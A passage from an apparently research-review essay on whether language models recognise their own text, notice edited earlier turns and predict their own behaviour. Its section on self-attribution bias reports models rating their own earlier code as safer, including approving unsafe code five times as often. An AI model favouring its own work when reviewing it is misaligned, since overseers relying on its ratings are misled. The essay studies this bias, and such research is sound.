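These failures are consistent with the entropy results, because a model's certainty can differ slightly on average between its own text and other text without the model being able to use that difference to judge whether it wrote a particular text. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) similarly reports that simple classifiers could use models' internal activity to distinguish the models' own news summaries from human ones. Telling a model's text from a person's is easier than telling it from another model's, which may explain why some earlier studies reported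 more success.

*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan et al., 2026) tested 21 models to find out why studies disagreed about whether models recognise their own text. Models did better when they compared two texts than when they judged one, and better when the text was in a user's message than when it was in the assistant's turn. They also tended to claim text as their own when they considered it well written. When two texts appeared in a user's message, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points by which the judging model led the other author on a public leaderboard. Accuracy fell below chance when the other author was much stronger.

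This habit doesn't fully explain the results. In the same format, the fitted accuracy against an equally ranked author was above chance for 21 of 23 model configurations, and clearly above chance for 17. This accuracy was closest to chance when models judged a single text in the assistant's turn, which is the format most like an agent rereading its own history and the one where Llama's entropy gap was largest.

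### Comparing words with an earlier plan

A model's reports about its own words can depend on a different mechanism than its certainty does. G. and Lindsey told Llama that researchers might have written the beginning of its answer, and asked it to judge afterwards whether they had. For five of the eight subjects, even a short inserted opening reliably led the model to report suspected interference.

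While reading "Think of a food", the model had stored internal activity that later tokens could draw on. After the answer was complete, the researchers then replaced this activity with what the model would have stored for a request to describe haggis, so the inserted opening now matched the stored request. The probability that the model would report an insertion had been between 0.56 and 0.99 across the five subjects. It fell below 0.01 for four of them and to 0.16 for the fifth. The opposite change could make the model deny writing an answer that it had produced freely.

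The change worked even when made just before the model gave its verdict, so the model seems to make the comparison only when asked. The researchers also split the change into a part related to surprise and entropy, which had no effect on the verdict, and the remainder, which reproduced the full effect.

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found a similar comparison in Claude models. He showed a model a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and forced it to answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to say that, the model usually called it an accident. But if he added the internal pattern for "bread" to the model's activity while it read the sentence, the model was more likely to accept the word as intended. It would then invent a reason for having thought of it.

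Adding the pattern for a random other word didn't have this effect in Claude Opus 4.1, and neither did adding the right pattern after the forced answer. The model was therefore comparing the word with something it had represented earlier. This kind of access to earlier representations is unreliable. In a separate test, Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named an injected concept in only about 20% of trials, even with the best settings.

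*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that newer models can sometimes tell when someone has inserted or edited their earlier turns. But their judgments depend heavily on cues such as formatting and whether the task succeeded, and they rarely mention the inserted text unless asked. A model may also return to its usual opinion without identifying the inserted text as foreign, so returning to that opinion isn't reliable evidence of recognition.

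### One model playing many characters

If a model can play many characters, it is unclear whose text counts as its own. In *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, G. (2026) had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct summarise news articles in 22 roles, including a librarian, a pirate and a dragon. The model then judged, both in these roles and as its ordinary Assistant character, whether it had written each summary.

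In the Assistant role, the model claimed its own summaries with a probability of about 0.85 and rarely claimed human-written ones. It claimed the base model's summaries about as often, so it was probably recognising text that it could have written. It also disclaimed famous passages it had memorised, even though it could predict them with great certainty, so low entropy isn't enough for it to claim a text.

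The other roles didn't judge each other symmetrically. The pirate claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, while the dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of 0.30. For distinctive roles like these, the best predictor of a claim was the difference

$$H_{\text{Assistant}}(\text{text}) - H_{\text{role}}(\text{text})$$

When playing a role, the model tended to claim a text as its own if it could predict the text with more certainty in that role than as the Assistant. G. also tried each of the 22 roles as the reference point in place of the Assistant. For seven of the eight most distinctive roles, the Assistant was among the three best reference points, and no other character worked as well overall.

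G. suggests that the model may be doing something like Bayesian inference about whether its current character or the Assistant wrote the text. The evidence is mostly correlational, and G. calls this interpretation speculative. Changing internal activity linked to entropy strongly affected whether the model claimed to have written a summary, but it did so for both its own summaries and human ones. This activity had no effect on the model's verdict about inserted openings, so even explicit recognition may involve more than one mechanism.

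### Predicting its own behaviour

Recognising past outputs is different from predicting future ones. In the card game, the model chose its first card badly because it misjudged which cards it would choose later. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can predict their own responses better than other models can.

The researchers asked each model questions about its own answers, such as what the second character would be if it were asked to continue a list of countries. The model had to reply without writing out the answer or any reasoning. Before special training, models did little better than always guessing the most common result. The researchers then trained each model on examples of its own behaviour, trained other models on the same examples, and tested them all on new kinds of tasks.

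| Model whose behaviour is being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so general ability can't explain the result. More training examples didn't close the gap. The researchers suggest that a model may internally simulate its answer and then work out the property it needs.

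Researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, without any examples of self-prediction. On questions where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time. At least some of a model's self-knowledge therefore seems to update when training changes its behaviour.

But the ability was narrow. Models did no better than guessing the most common result when predicting the length of a response, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They were also no better than other models at predicting whether a user's hint would sway them. On this task, Llama predicted itself with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 76.5%. An agent deciding between plans needs to predict long sequences of its own actions, which is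 much closer to the tasks the models failed.

Later studies disagree about whether models have privileged access, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer with the same data would lack. Lindsey describes an objection by Song and colleagues, who found that models are generally better at predicting models similar to themselves. A model is most similar to itself, and they found no advantage in self-prediction beyond what this similarity would explain. Lindsey thinks a model benefits from sharing learned concepts with the model it is predicting, which doesn't require it to inspect its own processing.

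A model that appears to introspect sometimes does no better than another model given the same information. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested whether a model could judge its own sampling temperature better than a different model could from the same prompt and output. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), it couldn't, because models based their answers on the style of the text. A colourful sentence could suggest a high temperature whatever the real setting was.

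Newer evidence is also mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour more than explanations by other models did, even stronger ones. But in *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each predicted how changes to a prompt would affect their own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still treated models' privileged access to themselves as a hypothesis.

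### Going easy on its own work

A model that recognises its own work may still judge it poorly. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on tasks such as reviewing code and judging the risk of an agent's actions. Each model rated the same action twice, once in a user's message and once after it had appeared in the model's own earlier turn. Models often rated the action as safer or more correct when it had appeared in their own turn.

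In one coding experiment, models rated patches before anyone ran the tests. When the patches appeared in a user's message, models rated a working patch above a broken one in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the patch appeared in the model's earlier turn, and to 89% when the model wrote and rated it in the same response. The ratings became less useful because they rose more for broken patches than for working ones. In another experiment, models were five times as likely to approve unsafe code when it appeared as their own earlier work. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer didn't consistently reduce the bias.

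The experiments on running sums left open whether it matters who wrote the text in the assistant's turn, but authorship seems to matter for ratings of code. Khullar and colleagues compared ratings for many pairs of author and judge, and found that the bias was largest when the judge had written the code itself. The bias was often much smaller or absent when another model's code appeared in the same position. However, it still appeared in a test of computer use where none of the actions came from the model being tested.

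Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, usually changing the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. The position of the code and its resemblance to what the model would write seem to matter more than telling the model who wrote it. A developer who tests an automated reviewer only on other people's code could therefore overestimate how well it will review its own code.

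Training a model to recognise its own text can make it favour that text. St. Amand and colleagues trained three models this way and then had them rank answers to general instructions. The two larger models usually ranked their own answers higher than before, while the smallest usually ranked its own lower. The researchers also trained GPT-OSS 20B to claim a Qwen model's text as its own. It then ranked the Qwen model's answers 1.14 places higher on average, so its preference depended on which text it had learned to claim.

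### Recognising a guess without discounting it

A model may recognise its own text without treating it as an intervention, which would mean no longer using its own choice as evidence about the hidden fact. In the prize-or-frog problem, the deluded model's forecast of the prize has zero entropy, while the correct forecast has 0.69 nats. Treating its own guess correctly would make the model less certain about what is in the box.

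The lower entropy that G. and Lindsey measured may be justified. A model that recognises its own style or can draw on its plan can reasonably be more certain about its next words. But that shouldn't make it more certain about what a command will print or where the prize is. Because G. and Lindsey averaged entropy over whole answers, their measurements can't separate these two kinds of certainty.

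Recognising text by its likelihood also fails in the purest case of self-delusion. A model that has learned the expert's records perfectly chooses each box half the time, as the expert does, so the words "opened box 1" are equally likely from either of them. To tell who chose, the model needs a reliable label or a record of how the choice was made. Even if it remembers intending to open box 1, it still has to know whether the intention came from evidence or a random guess.

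Greater certainty could also strengthen lock-in. Suppose the learner with the imaginary coin counts each of its own flips as four. After one head, its forecast of another rises to 5/6 instead of 2/3. The average forecast is still 1/2, because tails would lower the forecast as much as heads would raise it, but the chance that the first ten flips all match rises from 18% to 55%. A sampling temperature below 1 also increases certainty. In Llama's base model, entropy stayed roughly flat during generation at a temperature of 1 and fell at lower temperatures. Nobody has shown that recognition makes chat models settle on false claims in this way.

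Researchers could directly test whether a model uses authorship correctly by putting the same guess in its context, described either as the model's own random pick or as an informed person's choice, and comparing its forecasts of the next tool output. A model that used authorship correctly would be less certain of success when the guess was its own. Researchers would also need to test this with the guess in the model's own turn and in a notes file, because agents read their own words in both places. G. and Lindsey didn't test recognition in contexts that mix a model's words with tool outputs and files.
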